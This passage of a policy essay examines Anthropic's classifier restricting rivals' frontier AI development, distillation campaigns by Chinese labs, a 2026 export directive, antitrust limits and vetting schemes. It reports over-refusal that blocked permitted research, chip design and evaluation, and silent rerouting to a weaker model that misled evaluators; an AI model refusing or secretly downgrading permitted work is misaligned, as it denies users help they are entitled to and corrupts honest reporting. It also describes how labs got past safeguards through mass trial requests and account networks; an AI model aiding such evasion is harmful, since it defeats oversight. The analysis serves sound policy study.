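Companies can also warn each other. In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about unauthorised copying through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to The Insider. This should help especially against resellers, because one network may serve several laboratories. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a single tip could expose all three. But Alibaba's campaign came after the sharing began, and in September the US agencies still listed sharing between companies and cloud providers among the three steps they wanted immediately. Warnings about resellers also won't help companies identify an engineer who asks a few questions from a personal account.

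The agencies also advised that companies could route suspected distillers to less capable models without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). This is close to the hidden safeguard that Anthropic had withdrawn in June, but it is easier to defend because it depends on an account's suspicious behaviour and not just on the subject of a question. However, a legitimate company that runs automated jobs day and night could also look suspicious, and concealment would harm it as much as it harmed the customers Anthropic flagged by mistake.

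### The export-control directive of June 2026

The US government imposed the strictest barrier so far, though it did not target rival developers specifically. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Fable and Mythos models. The order covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

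Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter didn't give details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a bypass. The government hadn't published the order when lawyers examined it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

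Anthropic suspended both models for every customer, so American rivals lost access to Fable 5 along with Chinese rivals. The government later allowed release to specific trusted partners. It ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

While it lasted, the suspension was harder to evade than any classifier, since rivals couldn't trick a model that Anthropic had switched off. But it left every other Claude model available. Alibaba's campaign targeted Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Zhipu was distilling Opus 4.8 that same month. Moonshot unveiled K3 16 days after the directive ended, so losing Fable 5 for most of June evidently didn't delay it for long, though the company may have done most of the work on K3 before Fable 5 existed.

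### Where a blocked developer goes next

The best evidence that a safeguard can deter a determined developer comes from Zhipu, which tried to distill Fable's cybersecurity abilities before releasing its GLM 5.3 model. Anthropic says that its safeguards degraded these attempts until Zhipu gave up. It also says that it saw Zhipu employees switch to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker".

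If Anthropic's account is right, its safeguards worked against a large developer with staff, money and hundreds of false accounts, which decided that using Fable wasn't worth the effort. However, these were cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic has developed further than its classifier for model-building. Hacking is also probably easier to recognise in a request than a rival's training code, which looks much like everyone else's.

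Zhipu also carried on with other models, so the safeguard denied it only the difference between Fable and the best model it could still use. The estimates given earlier suggest that this difference is often small for development help. Determined developers can also get past some safeguards with enough effort. One laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 trial requests, most of which failed, then launched a larger campaign based on those that succeeded.

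A blocked developer can turn to another company's model, an open model or its own. Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, makes the last two options more attractive. The Insider reports that K3 beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's original fallback model, on several benchmarks, including some for programming, but remained behind Fable 5. Engineers at Moonshot and other laboratories may therefore get better help from K3 than from Opus 4.8. If distillation contributed to K3, the failure to stop distillation has also weakened the restriction on development help by improving the alternatives.

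K3's benchmark scores don't show that it can diagnose a stalled training run as well as Opus 4.8. Moonshot had published many of the results itself, and Hamit notes that outsiders couldn't fully assess them until the company released the weights.

### Which figures would settle it?

The evidence strongly suggests that neither contracts nor regional bans stop the least scrupulous developers. It supports the weaker claim that a good safeguard can make a particular model unattractive to a developer with alternatives. Nobody has published a comparable case for the frontier-development classifier.

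Anthropic could test the classifier on the development requests it has already attributed to Alibaba, SenseTime and Zhipu, and publish the share it flags. That would probably be a best case, because these laboratories were using models without the classifier and had no reason to disguise such requests. Even a high share would therefore show only that the classifier catches developers who aren't trying to hide from it, and a low one would badly damage Anthropic's argument.

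To find out whether safeguards reach the most determined developers, Anthropic would need to track what happens after a block. It could report how often accounts linked to a rival tried again, how many eventually got a useful answer from the stronger model, and how many came back under another name after a ban. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of a laboratory's development requests, but the laboratory recovers half of the lost help by persisting. The safeguard then blocks 40% of the help. In the earlier example where the dishonest rival's lead was especially harmful (*w* = 2), a ban with a safeguard had to block at least 37.5% of the help to do less harm than open access, so this safeguard would only just meet that threshold.

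A count of blocked requests wouldn't be enough to show how well the safeguard works, because a rival who switched to an equally good model would count as a success. Outside testers could measure how long engineers take to solve the same development problems with Fable 5 without its classifier, with the fallback model, and with the best open model. Combined with Anthropic's data on repeat attempts, the differences would give a reasonable estimate of how long the safeguard delays a determined rival.

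## Who else bears the cost, and could careful developers be let in?

A safeguard that delays a determined rival by a few weeks also delays people who aren't building a competitor. Some train models to study them, some release open models, and some design chips. Anthropic's business terms allow much of this work, so the classifier withholds help that these customers are permitted to use.

### What has happened so far

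The clearest evidence of harm comes from people who test models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the trouble outside evaluators had with Fable 5. Anthropic's classifiers screened every prompt, including prompts about AI model engineering. Most evaluators connected to the model directly, so they got no answer to flagged prompts. Claude Code passed flagged prompts to Opus 4.8 but recorded the switch in a separate log, so an evaluator who didn't search the logs would have credited some of Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5. The classifiers for cybersecurity and biology probably caused most of these problems, since they cover far more requests than the one for AI model engineering.

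Individual reports are easy to find but hard to combine into an overall estimate. One user wrote on a public forum that Fable 5 had switched to Opus 4.8 during a check of some doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. That looks like a clear false positive, though it did little harm, since the user thought the weaker model's answer was good and wouldn't have noticed the switch without being notified.

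Some researchers also changed their behaviour. A day after the launch, one safety researcher reported that almost none of his friends in the field could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and that they were very hesitant to use Fable 5. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he couldn't trust the best model in the world for his own model-building work. Both were reacting to the hidden version of the safeguard, so making it visible may have removed some of the hesitation.

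Anthropic hasn't published figures showing how often this happens today. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests than before, and that its biology safeguards fire 85% less often on elementary and medical questions. It gives no such figure for frontier development. Anthropic lists frontier development among the three categories with its lowest false positive rates, but doesn't give a separate rate for people who train models.

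The larger harms are still predictions. Critics expect safety research to slow and academics to fall too far behind to check companies' claims. Nobody seems to have measured either effect, but Fable 5's small advantage over its alternatives suggests that both are modest so far.

### Start-ups and chip designers

A start-up that builds its product on Claude can lose access to it if a rival of Anthropic tries to buy the company. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) recounts the case of Windsurf, which made a coding tool and relied on Anthropic as a main supplier. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access in 2025, when OpenAI was close to buying it. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

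Chip designers have a different problem, because when the classifier blocks them, it is working as intended. A start-up that designs accelerators doesn't compete with Claude, so the contract lets it ask for help, but accelerator design is on Anthropic's list of restricted work. Reporting the block as a false positive is therefore unlikely to help. An established chip maker with hundreds of specialists will miss Claude's help much less than the start-up will.

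Work on kernels can be valuable outside AI companies. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, Mythos 5.1 wrote kernels that made seven open biology models run up to 2.5 times as fast on an Nvidia H100 chip, with identical results. On large analyses, this cut the estimated cost of chip time by 30% to 60%. Anthropic says the job would normally take a team of engineers weeks, and that academic laboratories often can't afford it.

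The H100 is a common chip, so the classifier probably wouldn't stop a biologist who wanted the same thing. If her university had bought cheaper and less common accelerators, she might get the weaker model's attempt. Anthropic restricts kernels for "certain non-standard chips" without naming the chips, so she would have to try it to find out.

### Why safety research uses the same code

The same code can often be used to make a model safer or more capable. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a scoring program that rewards correct proofs makes the model better at mathematics, and one that rewards refusing to help with nerve agents makes it safer. Switching from one to the other might mean changing only a twenty-line scoring rule, while the thousands of lines that spread the work across many chips stay the same.

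Pretraining is similar. A researcher who wants a model to know nothing about dangerous virology has to remove the relevant papers from the training text, using the same kind of filter that other developers use against spam. She then has to pretrain the model to learn whether the filter worked.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model's internal numbers represent, also needs training runs of its own. One common method trains a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list of activations *h* as a sum of recurring patterns:

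*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a pattern, ideally one that matches something recognisable, such as French text or an attempt to deceive. Each *f* measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training penalises both the error in rebuilding *h* and the total size of the *f*s. The second penalty pushes most of the *f*s to zero, so a person can read off the few patterns that remain.

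This takes a lot of data. If each list has 8,192 two-byte numbers, the activations from one layer for a billion fragments of text fill about 16 terabytes. Processing them takes many chips, which can sit idle for the same reasons as a rival's. An interpretability researcher who pastes her logs into Claude sends nearly the same request as the engineer with the stalled run.

Anthropic can't solve this by exempting requests that mention safety, because rivals would then mention safety to get help. Safety work also actually overlaps in part with work that makes models stronger, since a better tool for finding faults inside a model can help its developer improve it.

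The damage is limited because most academic safety work uses small models and few chips, far below the scale of the work Anthropic says it wants to stop. The few outside groups that work with very large models are the most likely to be affected. Unfortunately, they are also best placed to check the leading companies' claims about safety. Anthropic's own safety researchers, meanwhile, can use Claude without the restriction.

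### Does the restriction concentrate power?

Dean Ball called the original measure "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI, and Lambert described it in Interconnects as market entrenchment. They worry that the leading company uses its best model to build the next one, while others are not allowed to, so its lead keeps growing.

On the rough estimates given earlier, a laboratory with Mythos 5 would finish projects about 1.2 times as fast as one whose best model was four months older. Suppose the leader starts four months ahead and keeps its best model to itself. In the first year it gains about 2.4 months (0.2 × 12), so its lead grows to 6.4 months. The estimated advantage over a laboratory six months behind is about 1.3 times, so in the second year the leader gains another 3.6 months and its lead reaches ten months. If everyone could use the model, the lead would stay at four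 months.

A smaller lead grows much more slowly. With a one-month lead and the same advantage per month of lead, the leader would gain only about two and a half weeks in the first year. The calculation also assumes that the laboratories are otherwise equal and that followers learn nothing from the leader's published ideas or products, so it probably overstates the growth in both cases.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the restricted work is narrow and that rivals can still use weaker models. The first point is only partly convincing. Anthropic describes the blocked tasks as a "narrow set", but on the same help page it calls its safeguards "intentionally broad". The tasks are a small share of traffic, but the restriction isn't narrow for rivals, because it covers distributed training infrastructure, which every frontier developer needs.

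The second half is stronger, at least for now. Opus 5, which doesn't have the classifier, roughly matched Mythos 5 within months. Brookings says that OpenAI's and Google's models had made similar leaps in coding, and that Chinese open models cost far less. It quotes the investor Martin Casado, who sees an 80% chance that a start-up seeking his firm's support is using a Chinese open model. So the classifier alone probably adds little to Anthropic's lead. Keeping its strongest model for internal use, as Anthropic reportedly does, could add much more, and removing the classifier wouldn't change that.

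But this reply also weakens the case for the restriction. If rivals lose so little help that Anthropic's lead hardly grows, the careless ones hardly slow down either. The restriction could bring a large safety benefit while adding little to Anthropic's power only if it slowed careless developers much more than careful ones, and a classifier that reads requests can't tell them apart.

Even a small restriction gives one company the authority to decide which research is acceptable. Researchers learned in June that Anthropic could restrict ordinary work in their field overnight, without giving them a say.

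### When may a company refuse to serve a rival?

In the United States, a company can generally refuse to sell to a competitor. Brookings notes that under a Supreme Court decision such refusals aren't necessarily illegal even for a monopolist. The exceptions are narrow. In a 1985 case, *Aspen Skiing*, the Court ruled against a company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen. The company had ended a joint ticket with the fourth mountain's owner and then refused to sell that owner lift tickets even at full price. It seemed willing to lose money to hurt a rival.

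A developer that Anthropic had cut off might make a similar argument, since Anthropic had been selling it the same help at a profit. The developer would probably lose, because Anthropic could point to safety as a legitimate reason and doesn't look like a monopolist. Brookings cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of the market for business customers at the end of 2025, ahead of OpenAI with 27% and Google with 21%. US courts rarely treat a 40% share as a monopoly.

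Competition law is much stricter about agreements between competitors than about one company's decision to refuse a customer. If Anthropic refuses alone, the rival can go to OpenAI or Google, and both have a reason to welcome the business. If all three agreed to refuse, they would close almost 90% of that market, and none of them would risk losing the customer to the others. A court could rule the agreement illegal without finding that any of them was a monopolist. Companies that merely copy each other's policies are usually safe, but a message between them about which developers to refuse could be evidence of an agreement.

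Acting alone is therefore legally safest but achieves little, while a joint refusal would withhold much more help and carry much more legal risk.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust action may deter laboratories even from cooperation that clearly benefits the public. The paper's examples include testing each other's models, sharing incident reports, and agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold. Felstead wants lawmakers and regulators to specify which kinds of cooperation are legally safe. Anthropic asked for such guidance in 2024.

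A joint refusal to help another developer would be harder to defend than most of these examples, because it would burden that developer and leave the refusing laboratories with a weaker competitor. Laboratories that agree to pause bear the burden themselves, though even a pause raises questions because it restricts output.

For refusals by a single company, Brookings endorses a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator to ban unreasonable discrimination between customers in similar situations. The ban would require a new law, which Brookings considers unlikely. Under such a rule, Anthropic could probably still refuse a developer with weak safeguards, as long as it applied the same test to everyone and served those who passed.

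### How Anthropic admits checked users

Anthropic already applies tests of this kind in two other fields. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, relaxes cybersecurity safeguards for professionals at three levels.

| Level | Work it allows | What applicants must show | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Identity, a description of the work, basic account security | No default limit | Two days |
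| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, writing exploits | Also a track record or accreditation, background checks, controlled devices | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Also authority to test them, and why the lower level isn't enough | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top level. An applicant who qualifies only for a lower level gets that level while the review continues. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

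Approval normally covers only work on the applicant's own systems. A security firm that wants to serve clients needs a second approval, usually on the condition that clients receive finished work and never prompt the model themselves. This arrangement would also help with the earlier problem of a consultant passing Claude's help on to a rival who never accepted the terms.

The programme for life sciences is newer. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by August. They use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, while everyone else's requests about biological research still go to an Opus model. As of September, only US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's other safeguards still apply to these users, so if a biologist in the programme trains very large models, the classifier may still block her questions about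 infrastructure.

OpenAI runs similar schemes for biology. It asks applicants to prove their identity and affiliation, and to have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. It also considers the institution's governance, biosafety and security, according to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

No company appears to offer a similar access programme for AI research. Anthropic mentions only cyberdefence and biology in its plans for wider access to Fable 5. Other developers have less need for such a programme, since none has announced a safeguard like Anthropic's.

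Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes the closest thing to a way in for careful developers. The programme gives safety researchers free credits, normally worth $1,000, but no unreleased models and no exemption from the usage policy. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask for an exemption, which favours people with connections. Those who study ways to get past a model's safeguards can apply to a separate bug bounty programme. A developer could also ask Anthropic to approve a competing use under the contract, but nothing in the contract suggests that approval would switch off the classifier.

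### What would a programme for rival developers need?

In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic checks whether an applicant has a legitimate purpose. A rival developer's purpose is to build a frontier model, which is what Anthropic wants to restrict. A programme for rivals would instead have to examine how they look after the models they build.

It could start by separating small projects from large ones. A standard estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

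6 × number of weights × number of text fragments.

A university laboratory that trains a model with a billion weights on 20 billion fragments of text uses about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk when its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, over 80,000 times as many. Anthropic could admit the laboratory after checking its identity and computing budget, much as it does for Defense Access. It would also need to ask which model the project starts from, because removing the safeguards from a powerful open model takes very little computing.

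A frontier rival would have to prove that its safeguards matched its model's dangers. The risk reports, security standards and outside reviews discussed earlier could provide the evidence. Anthropic's existing checks wouldn't be enough, because they mostly cover how an organisation protects its access to Claude rather than how it protects its own model.

Because Anthropic has a conflict of interest, an independent reviewer such as METR would have to judge the developer, and it could tell Anthropic only whether the developer had passed. The developer would need a way to appeal, and the reviewer shouldn't depend on either company for most of its income.

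A government could do the judging instead, but the record from 2026 isn't encouraging. In June the Trump administration approved roughly 20 customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* reports Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that officials were deciding company by company who got access, with no law, process or oversight.

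Governments may also care more about nationality than about safeguards. Techzine reports that Anthropic invited the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to join Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive use of Mythos, and then told it that access was no longer possible. No one has suggested that ENISA was careless. A French developer could meet every safety requirement and still be refused.

Trade secrets are a further obstacle. An engineer who pastes training code into Claude sends her employer's methods to a competitor's servers, and the rules for the cybersecurity programme generally require Anthropic to keep such data to look for misuse. Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would store the data on the customer's own cloud systems, where by default the customer's staff do any human review. That would protect a rival's secrets but leave the rival to report its own violations.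 The independent reviewer could inspect flagged records instead. This would also reduce the antitrust risk, because competitors can violate antitrust law by exchanging sensitive information directly.

Finally, the programme would need a way to withdraw access. Approval could lapse every six months unless the developer submitted up-to-date evidence, and a serious breach could suspend it at once. If Anthropic could end access at its sole discretion, as it can in cybersecurity, a rival would hesitate to rely on the programme. Withdrawal would also come too late if a developer dropped its safeguards after finishing its model, because it would keep everything it had built with Claude's help.

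### Making good conduct pay

In the earlier example, the honest rival has a speed of 1.0, while the dishonest one reaches 1.048 despite the safeguard. If vetting gives the honest rival full access, its speed rises to 1.3, which is 0.252 above the dishonest rival's. Vetting therefore reverses the selection effect, provided that the honest rival is careful enough to pass. It also tests carefulness directly, so Anthropic no longer has to assume that developers who break its terms are the careless ones.

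Whether rivals would apply depends on what they could get by cheating. Suppose again that Claude's help is worth $10 million to a rival and the expected penalty for breaking the terms is $100,000. With only the contract to deter it, the rival gains $9.9 million by cheating, so it will pay at most $100,000 for vetting and better safeguards. If a safeguard blocks 80% of the help, cheating yields only $1.9 million, and the rival will pay up to $8.1 million to get in honestly. If the safeguard blocks only 30%, the rival will pay up to $3.1 million.

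So vetting gives developers much more reason to behave well when the safeguard works. The offer also has to be valuable, because help that saves a month or two a year won't persuade a company to rebuild its security, though it might persuade one that was already close to the standard.

The programme would speed up AI development. In the earlier harm calculation, each unit of the honest rival's extra speed did 0.5 units of harm, so an extra 0.3 units of speed would add 0.15. The programme would also remove the dishonest rival's lead, which did 0.048*w* units of harm. By this calculation, it would reduce total harm only if *w* were above about 3.1, which is a high value.

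The case for the programme is stronger if a careful developer's lead does good in itself, for example by leaving time to study a danger before careless developers reach it. If *w* is 0, each unit of that lead would have to do about 0.6 units of good to make up for the extra speed. The calculation also leaves out developers that improve their safeguards to qualify. People who mainly fear the pace of the whole field would still have little reason to want the programme.

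Vetting also favours large companies, which already have the lawyers, auditors and security staff that a five-person start-up would have to hire. Anthropic softens this in cybersecurity by letting small testing firms without formal accreditation offer other evidence, such as having two certified testers and a recent client reference. Reviewing applications also takes staff. High demand had already delayed decisions on Red Team Access beyond the two-week target, and the scheme for safety researchers receives thousands of applications a month.

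Open-source developers would have the most difficulty passing the test. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't protect them from theft or stop users from removing the safeguards. It might pass while its models were weak, but a strict test would exclude it once they reached the frontier. Lambert thinks an open ecosystem is safer than control by one private company, so he would probably see the test itself as the problem.

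### Dropping the ban, or making rules for everyone

Anthropic could instead drop the restriction on development help and keep its rules against distillation. Researchers and chip designers would get Fable 5's full help again, and nobody would have to judge anyone's safeguards. Careless developers would get the help too. That might do very little harm while other models are nearly as good, but it would do more if Anthropic's best model pulled far ahead.

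Public rules could require every developer of dangerous models to test and secure them and to report serious incidents, regardless of which AI helped build the models. Felstead points out that parts of the EU's AI Act already raise the minimum standard in this way. Such rules would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, which answers much of the complaint about power, and they could exempt a small laboratory with a harmless model.

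Laws also take years to pass and are hard to enforce abroad. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a framework under which the US government can examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but it was voluntary and still incomplete that month. A classifier can at least affect developers whose governments won't regulate them. In countries that do regulate, a vetting programme could use a public standard instead of a test that Anthropic wrote for its own competitors.
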